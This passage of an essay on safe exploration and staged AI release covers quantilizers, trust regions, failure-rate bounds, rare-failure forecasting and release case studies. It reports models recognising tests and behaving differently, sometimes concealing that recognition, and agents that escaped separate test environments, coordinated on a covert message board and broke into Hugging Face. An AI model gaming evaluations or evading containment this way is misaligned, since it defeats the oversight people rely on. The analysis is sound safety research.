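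Later versions changed how the algorithm defines and uses the safe set. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) requires a setting to satisfy several safety constraints at once, and takes the safe set directly from the Gaussian process's margins, without a separate limit on the rate of change. The assumption about the rate of change moves into the statistical model. According to *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022), a Gaussian process treats performance at any finite group of settings as random values with a joint normal distribution. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduces StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe region and then looks for the best setting inside it.

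A developer could use the same logic to decide how many prompts per hour to accept from each customer, but it is doubtful that the effects would change smoothly with the limit. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, chained programs stalled under one hourly limit and spread quickly under a slightly higher one.

### Trust regions

SafeOpt decides which settings are safe to try. A trust region instead limits how far a system can move before the data behind the move stop being reliable. John Schulman and colleagues used the idea in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. The system's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One round of the method has four steps:

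1. The system acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records the situations, actions and scores.
2. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that situation.
3. It uses these records to estimate how well other policies would do. If a new policy would take an action twice as often as the old one, that action counts double.
4. It adopts the policy with the best estimate among those close enough to the old one, and then collects new data.

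The reweighting in step 3 corrects for the new policy's different actions, but not for the different situations those actions lead to. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system sends 10% of patients to a fast lane, and the records show that those patients wait much less than others. The records are still a fair guide to sending 12%, but they are useless for deciding whether to send 90%, because the fast lane would fill up and slow down.

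Schulman and colleagues proved that a new policy's true performance is at least

estimated performance − *C* × *D*,

where *D* is the largest difference between the two policies in any situation. The constant *C* increases with how much a single action can matter and how far ahead the system plans. A step that raises the estimate by more than the penalty is certain to be an improvement, provided the estimate is accurate for the old policy's situations. In practice the proven penalty permits only tiny steps, so the method instead keeps the average difference below a fixed limit, which gives up the strict guarantee.

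The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between two options is *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)), where *p* is the old probability of one option and *r* the new one. With a limit of 0.01, the hospital's system could go from sending 10% of patients to the fast lane to sending just under 15%. Going straight to 90% would be about 176 times the limit. But fourteen permitted steps would take the system past 90%, so a trust region is a step cap and doesn't limit the total change. It helps because the system collects new data after each step, which can show that the fast lane is filling up. Collecting that data is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital each round takes time and involves real patients.

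In 2017, Schulman and colleagues introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimization, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Also in 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues added limits on expected harm to the trust-region method. Without such limits, a trust region protects only against errors in the estimated score. If the score rewards harmful behavior, a series of small, well-measured steps will quite reliably produce that behavior.

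### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, addressed this problem of a flawed score in her 2016 work on quantilizers. A system that always chooses the action with the highest score may choose something terrible that the score fails to penalise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

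A quantilizer starts from a familiar distribution of actions, such as the trades that human professionals make. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people take them. The limit on harm takes three steps to derive:

1. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the familiar distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action in the top fraction has *Q*(*a*) = *P*(*a*)/*q*, and an action below it has *Q*(*a*) = 0. (If an action straddles the boundary, the quantilizer includes only part of its probability.) So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *P*(*a*)/*q*.
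2. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action causes, which may be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) over all actions, which is at most the sum of *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q*.
3. The sum of *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) is the expected harm of the familiar distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times as large.

If *q* is 0.05, expected harm is at most 20 times what it is under the familiar distribution. Nobody has to know in advance what kind of harm might occur, as long as the average harm under familiar behaviour is low enough that 20 times as much would be tolerable.

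Suppose there are 10,000 equally common trades, and one of them would cause other people to lose 1 million. That trade also looks the most profitable.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful trade | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| At random from familiar trades | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.05 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
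| Always the highest score | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same limit for every possible kind of harm. But the limit loosens as the quantilizer becomes more selective. Choosing from the top 5% is roughly as selective as taking the best of 20 random attempts. If only one human attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and its expected harm could then be a million times that of a random human attempt. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well.

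The limit also weakens when harm depends on a combination of actions. If a quantilizer makes three separate choices with *q* = 0.05, a particular sequence can become 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely as it was under familiar behaviour.

A more basic objection is that the familiar distribution may itself be unsafe. If one human trade in 1,000 is fraudulent, and fraud scores well, the quantilizer may commit fraud in one trade in 50. Behaviour safe for people may also be unsafe for an AI system running as many copies. One trader who sells a stock does little harm, but a million copies selling it at the same moment could cause the crash the method was supposed to prevent. The average harm of human trading doesn't include such a crash, because people have never traded that way.

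Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) later applied the idea to systems that receive corrupted scores, for example from a faulty sensor. They found that choosing at random among good options, instead of always seeking the highest score, partly solves the problem under some assumptions. Like Taylor's limit, this method works better when most of the high scores among the system's starting options are genuine.

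### What a clean test record shows

All of these methods need evidence that some starting point is safe, often a series of tests without a failure. If each use of a system fails independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

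With no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. A popular product might reach ten million uses within days, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would then mean 3,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05, a record of 10,000 harmless human actions would be consistent with harm in as many as 6 of every 1,000 choices.

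The upper bound is not a prediction, and the true rate may be zero. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after seeing the clean record, expect about 1,000 failures in ten million uses. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the system would expect fewer.

The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each of them 100 times, the resulting 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. The upper bound would then be close to 3%.

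The same arithmetic can help set a step cap. After *n* uses without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next *m* uses is at most about 3*m*/*n*, with the same 95% confidence. That limit is about six failures for a developer that follows 10,000 clean uses with 20,000 more, and also for one that follows a million with two million. This is a reason to make each step a fixed multiple of the number of clean uses so far instead of a fixed number of users. This approach works only if the developer notices failures when they happen, conditions stay the same, and six failures would be tolerable.

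OpenAI ran a large test of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable model yet. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 results from the previous model on the same tasks. It flagged neither model for the worst category of behaviour, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

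For that worst category, the 95% upper bound is about 5.5 in 100,000, or 550 in ten million similar tasks. This bound assumes that the tasks were independent and that the monitor missed nothing. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. In a later addition to the document, it cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

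### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures ignores how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it refuses in one test might get a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability.

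They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They then measured the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful answer. In most experiments, they calculated this from the model's probabilities for successive words, which takes much less computation than asking the same question thousands of times.

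The forecasting method converts each probability *p* in a small test set to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending it gives the likely probability for the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, predicts such a line for many distributions.

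For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the number of zeros keeps halving, as it did here from eight to four, the worst query in 10,000 will produce it 1 time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 will produce it 1 time in 10. A developer that ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures and not realize how quickly the risk was rising.

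Jones and colleagues tested forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries against the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

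They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each assistant chose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

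An error of a factor of ten is large for calculating an exact cap, but small enough for a useful warning. A developer could also track the highest elicitation probability in real use and stop expanding before it gets too high. The method's main weakness is that it assumes test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers learn from failed attempts or ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can distort them. The experiments covered increases of at most about a thousandfold.

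### When models recognise a test

Unlike a bridge or a drug, an AI model that can tell testing from deployment may behave differently in each. If it does, ordinary use lies outside the tested region, and repeating the same kind of test won't extend the region to cover it.

Recent models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

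These results don't show how often models think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on it. Reading a model's written reasoning gives only a partial answer. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

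The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that one Anthropic model cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, and in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version. Peralice did this work within a few days and calls it very tentative.

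Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings while they write software. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use. Performance apparently depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61% of the time when its reasoning identified the true purpose, but only 23% of the time when it took the exercise for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

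A developer therefore can't correct its results by assuming that models always behave better in tests. If it ran 10,000 tests without a failure and the model recognised 80% of them as tests, it could count only the other 2,000, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 to 15 in 10,000 uses. But this calculation requires knowing which tests the model recognised, and it assumes the rest are typical of real use. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

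Making tests more realistic helps, but has limits. OpenAI showed another model pairs of simulated and original coding sessions, and the model mistook the simulated one for the original 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, although the originals came from several different models.

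Developers can also extend the tested region through small-scale real use. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The blog thezvi quotes the company acknowledging that the model then behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. According to OpenAI, improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The company now thinks tests should match both the tasks a model will face and how long it will work on them.

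## Releasing AI models in stages

Small-scale use extends a tested region only if someone has decided beforehand what to watch for and what would make them stop. A staged release is a plan for doing this. The developer releases a system to successively larger groups, or with successively wider permissions, and each stage depends on what the last one showed. The plan has five parts. Suppose a hospital wants to introduce an AI agent that answers patients' emails:

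- The group is everyone who uses or encounters the system at this stage, such as the patients of one clinic.
- The permissions are what the system may do, such as drafting replies that a nurse must approve.
- The observation period is how long the hospital waits before deciding about the next stage, such as six weeks.
- The condition for going on is the result that would justify the next stage, such as nurses having to correct fewer than one draft in fifty.
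- The stopping rule says which results would end the stage and who can act on them. For example, the head nurse might switch the agent off after a single dangerous reply.

Results can also be too poor to justify moving to the next stage but not bad enough to trigger the stopping rule. If nurses correct one draft in twenty but none of the errors is dangerous, the hospital keeps the agent at one clinic until the drafts improve. Without this middle option, people will tend to move to the next stage anyway, because stopping seems too drastic for moderately disappointing results.

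### A drug trial with no pause between volunteers

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. All six soon fell gravely ill because the drug made their immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. None died, but *Living in LALA land?*, a history of research on such antibodies, says that some suffered permanent injury.

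The group was small, but the dose looked tiny only in comparison with the doses given to monkeys. According to the review article *TGN1412*, a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the drug's target may explain why the drug was so much more potent in people. The review also describes the monkeys' release of low levels of cytokines as a missed warning.

The trial staff also gave all six men the drug within a short time, before anyone could see how the first man reacted. If they had dosed one man and waited until the next day, the same mistake about the dose would probably have injured one person instead of six.

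The TGN1412 trial had followed the accepted methods of the time, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. An expert group under Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, which the European Medicines Agency later adopted. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* attributes the agency's 2007 guideline directly to the trial. Researchers should now leave enough time between dosing the first volunteers to see how each one reacts.

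Researchers also changed how they choose the first dose. They used to find the highest dose that did animals no visible harm and give people a fraction of it. *Clinical development methodology for infusion-related reactions with monoclonal antibodies* describes the newer approach, which starts from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. A developer could similarly start an AI agent with the fewest permissions that let it do anything useful, instead of a fraction of the permissions an earlier model handled safely.

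The agency revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. Researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people, but experience with similar drugs had not been enough to make the new one safe. The revision took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, and extended the guidance to trials that combine several early stages in one plan and adapt that plan as results arrive.

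### An update sent to every computer at once

CrowdStrike makes security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released an update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and the update made Windows crash (CrowdStrike, 2024). It affected 8.5 million computers (Infosecurity Magazine, *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*) and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare.

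CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been offline, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Many crashed again on every restart before they could download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The stopping rule worked fairly quickly, but by then the update had reached nearly everyone.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of these computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault was so obvious that watching those computers for an hour would have been enough to save the rest. The damage was worse because the software ran at the deepest level of Windows, where an error in a 40-kilobyte file could crash the whole computer.

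CrowdStrike had followed its standard testing process when it introduced the new detection feature in February 2024, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). But it seems to have tested the frequent updates that use such features less thoroughly, as Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Admits it Doesn’t ‘Canary’ Test all Updates* (2024) points out. After the failure, the company promised to send each update to a small "canary" group before gradually larger ones. It also planned to monitor more closely, test whether it could reverse an update, and give customers more control, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

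Releasing a security update in stages may leave computers that don't have it yet open to attack. The right observation period depends on how quickly faults appear and how urgently people need the update. An hour is long enough to notice that computers are crashing, but too short to notice that an AI model is making its users more dependent on it.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. It withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious uses, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). People worried especially about fake news. OpenAI instead released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

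Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was limiting the model's capability rather than the number of users. OpenAI could not undo a release, but it could decide not to publish the next version. Between releases, it could see whether people misused the smaller versions, and it shared larger ones with research partners. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

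When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference suggested that the final release added little danger from more convincing text. OpenAI also hoped that publishing the model would help people detect text written by it.

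Other organisations had released larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back any longer would have achieved less. Staging a release gains a developer time only while comparable models are unavailable elsewhere. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) calls the original decision to withhold the model unusual. By 2026, the three leading American developers were all restricting early access to their most capable models.

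### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and an attacker could use the same ability to break into that software. Anthropic claimed the software industry needed time to prepare, as the programmer Willison (2026) reported that day. Anthropic therefore limited who could use the model and for what.

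The first group consisted of about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that the partners would use the model for defensive security work and that Anthropic would share what it learned with the industry. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for the partners' use of the model.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed several weeks of work with Anthropic's partners, the security industry and the US government, but it names no result that triggered the expansion.

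Anthropic learned that people could no longer check, report and repair flaws as fast as they were found. A defender who knows about a flaw but hasn't repaired it is still exposed, so the number of repairs would be a better condition for continuing the release than the number of discoveries.

Anthropic said that before offering general access, it needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that no developer had built these yet, as far as it knew. It later offered versions called Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit the model in dangerous areas, while the Mythos versions stayed with vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic reached a larger group by restricting what that group could do with it.

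The US government interrupted the release by ordering Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. Since governments can also stop a release, customers may need a fallback even when the developer is satisfied with the results.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that it was the company's first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, received the model first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

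Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". This timetable had no stated condition that the first organisations' experience had to meet. The main protection in the wider release was that the version for paying customers refuses to build working attacks on software, while vetted organisations in Daybreak can use more of the model's abilities.

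Customers can also adopt Astra in stages. OpenAI lets organisations restrict the model to approved websites and desktop applications, control what it uploads and downloads, and require a person's approval before important actions. A firm can start with tight settings and relax them later. This can reveal problems that OpenAI can't observe in advance because they depend on the firm's own data and staff.

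Google announced its own model on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, said it was for coding, office work and cyber defence and would be "rolling out soon". The first users came from the Fairwind Program, which Google had opened earlier that month to governments and other trusted defenders. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, said the program had more than 650 partners and would give them time to strengthen their systems before attackers could exploit the new capabilities.

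Google said it would use the early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before giving more people access, and it set no date, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though users of the free service still had to wait.

On the same day, Google published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of protection against attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help. Google's systems examine each request in context, look for harmful requests that seem innocent, and monitor the model's reasoning so they can interrupt a conversation. In Google's tests, Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages or emails in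 0.7% of cases. Google also extended access to the Fairwind Program.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's broader argument is that developers should release a series of gradually more capable models instead of developing a very capable one in secret and releasing it all at once. It calls this iterative deployment. A staged release introduces one model to successive groups, whereas iterative deployment introduces successive models to society. The company made the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), and it has three main steps:

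1. Developers can't predict in a laboratory everything that people will do with a model, so they have to learn some of it from real use.
2. Problems are easier to correct while models are relatively weak, and the corrections can make the next model safer.
3. People, institutions and governments need time and direct experience to adapt, and a series of moderate changes gives them more of both than one large change.

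OpenAI's early experience supports the claim that misuse is hard to predict before release. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company explained that it had worried about disinformation from its language models, but that the misuse it detected included spam for dubious medical products. Laboratory tests for political propaganda would not have revealed the spam.

The argument depends most on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 made sense if dangerous capabilities might arrive in a sudden jump. In its 2025 account, OpenAI contrasts that approach with its later view that progress is continuous, which would mean that the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. But if a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, years of experience with them may not help.

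The case also leaves out that a series of public releases may speed up the progress society is trying to adapt to, because each release brings the developer revenue and shows competitors what is possible. OpenAI could reply that secret development wouldn't necessarily be slower and would leave everyone else less prepared. That seems right if competitors would make the same discoveries anyway, but it is unclear whether they would invest as much without seeing a successful product.

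### Trusted users are not a sample of misusers

Releasing a model to a trusted group first may show whether it is useful and reliable, but it reveals little about how criminals will use it. For example, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on organisations that apply, permits sensitive tasks only for defence and research, and requires organisations to track which employees use the model. An organisation that passes these checks is unlikely to use the model for crimes such as attacking a hospital.

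Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use a model for a serious attack. Ten million customers would include about 1,000 such people, but a group of 10,000 vetted security staff might include none. The staff would almost certainly go a month without misusing the model, whether or not the safeguards worked.

One reply is that the first stage doesn't need to predict misuse if it makes misuse less damaging. If defenders fix a software flaw before the wider release, an attacker who later gets access to the model can't exploit it. This is a good reason to give the model first to the organisations whose software matters most, but early access works only against dangers that defenders can remove in time. Giving biologists early access won't protect the public from a pathogen the way fixing software protects a bank.

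Developers can also study misuse directly by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards. They could also add a stage between trusted partners and the general public, admitting a random sample of ordinary applicants and monitoring them closely. A developer that admitted 1% of the ten million would expect to admit about ten of the 1,000 would-be attackers. This would provide some evidence of real misuse while exposing the public to far less of it, although patient attackers might behave well until the monitoring relaxed.

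### A stage can become a date in the calendar

A developer may move to each stage of a release on a date it chose beforehand, so that the release is staged only in form. OpenAI's last GPT-2 release shows how this can happen. The company had said what could change its plan, but it went ahead in November partly to complete its demonstration of staged release, even though others had already published larger models.

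Argon is harder to judge. Google made wider access conditional on stronger safeguards, and it described some when it opened access. But it published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the work took thirteen days or Google had always meant to wait that long. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that Google had already said which paying customers would be among the first to get access.

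A fixed schedule can still be useful. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to a new group every hour, someone watching the first group would have had time to stop the rollout. A delay also gives defenders time to repair their software, regardless of how the developer chose the release date. But waiting indefinitely is risky. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

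The most important choice in a staged release is what to do when there is no evidence. A developer that collects no reports will widen the release if its rule is to continue unless something goes wrong, but will keep it at its current size if it must first show that the safeguards work. The developer should therefore write down the condition for widening the release before each stage begins, including how much use it needs to observe, because a short record without failures is weak evidence of safety. Someone who doesn't benefit from an early launch should also have the power to delay it.

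### Use inside the company

Limiting outside access to a model doesn't limit how its developer uses it. By the time Google opened Argon to paying customers, its own engineers had used the model to change hundreds of files in Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser. According to Digital Trends, Google credited Argon with increasing the code that AI agents submitted inside the company by more than 35% and reducing the share of changes that engineers had to reverse by nearly a third. These benefits also show how much work a model can do inside a company before most customers can use it.

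The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger reason for concern. The agents came from OpenAI's own test environment, so rules about which customers could use a model would not have prevented the break-in. Restricting outside access for longer can make the problem worse if the developer keeps expanding its own use, because fewer outsiders will have enough experience with the model to notice what is going wrong.

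A developer can apply the same five parts internally. It can decide in advance what would end the trial, start with a few employees and a model that has no access to the open internet, and observe the model for a set time. OpenAI did something like this in its monitored staff trial of the model built for very long tasks. Some people also propose mandatory waiting periods before internal use.

Internal stages may be easier to monitor, since the company controls the computers and knows every user. But they are harder for outsiders to check, and employees may have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing the code that trains the next model. In internal stages, permissions may therefore matter more than the number of users.

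## When small steps are not safe

Pilots, step caps and staged releases all assume that a small step does little damage and reveals what a larger one would do. That assumption holds only under three conditions:

- Harm grows with the size of the step, so a small step can cause only a little of it.
- Harm shows before the next step, while there is still time to stop.
- The next step resembles the last, so the results of one are a guide to the other.

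### Harm that does not depend on size

In the earlier two-period example, a 5% pilot was worth 7.75 and full release only 3, because a harmful product in one twentieth of the market did one twentieth of the damage. Suppose instead that a harmful product causes the full loss of 30 however small the release. The pilot still earns 0.05 now. With probability 0.8 the product is safe, and the developer releases the rest and earns 10. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and the developer loses 30 even though it releases nothing more. The pilot is worth 0.05 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.05.

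| Choice now | Harm proportional to size | Full harm at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 3 | 3 |
| Release 5% | 7.75 | 2.05 |
| Release nothing, if the truth arrives only through use | 2 | 2 |
| Release nothing, if the truth arrives anyway | 8 | 8 |

The pilot still reveals whether the product is harmful, but only after the whole loss has occurred. A pilot of any other size *x* is worth 2 + *x*, so shrinking it only reduces earnings. The developer should release everything, or release nothing if it has a good enough chance of learning the truth by waiting.

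Most real harms probably lie between these extremes. If a share *k* of the loss follows from any release and the rest is proportional to the release's size, the 5% pilot is worth 7.75 − 5.7*k*. That is 4.9 when *k* is one half, and the pilot is worth more than full release as long as *k* is below five sixths. A pilot can therefore be worthwhile even when harm is far from proportional to size.

A cap on users also does little if the harm depends on the AI's permissions. If an AI agent can delete files from an archive shared by all of a hospital's clinics, it can wipe the archive even if only ten doctors use it, so the trial should limit which files the agent can reach.

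### Harm that spreads by itself

A small start also protects less if the harm then grows without any further decision, as with the crops in the ruin argument. If harm grows by a share *g* each period, a start *k* times smaller reaches the size of the larger start after ln *k*/ln(1 + *g*) periods. At 50% growth per period, starting twenty times smaller delays the harm by ln 20/ln 1.5, or about seven periods, and starting another twenty times smaller adds only about seven more. At 10% growth per period, the first reduction would delay the harm by about 31 periods.

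The value of the delay depends on what triggers a response. If staff inspect the system after ten periods regardless, starting small leaves them with one twentieth of the harm a large start would have caused. But if they respond only once the harm is large enough to notice, they find the same amount of harm about seven periods later than they would have after a large start. In that case, the extra time helps only if they use it to prepare.

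The harm shrinks if people remove it faster than it grows. If it grows by half each period, they have to remove more than a third of it in that time. A developer can estimate in advance whether it could do this, for example by running an exercise to time how long its staff take to find and shut down stray copies of an agent.

Spread can also turn many small tests into one large one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been placed in separate test environments by OpenAI, which expected them to work independently. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided the work and shared their discoveries. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents used a covert message board and 700 took part in the attack. It would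 have been hard to predict what the group could do from a limit on each agent.

### Steps that are reversible one at a time

Harm can grow in proportion to use and still go unnoticed until it is too late to undo. The developer of an AI adviser that can only talk might check before launch that no single answer can do much damage. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that the system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so what the developer measured keeps changing after launch. If a user verifies nine answers in ten at first and one in ten a year later, she acts on nine times as many unchecked mistakes, even though the model is the same.

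Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
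2. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content.
3. Organisations that hand over work to AI outcompete those that don't, so each has a good reason to take the next step.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with little economic weight have less political influence, and a culture made mostly by AI may persuade them that handing over more is natural.
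5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

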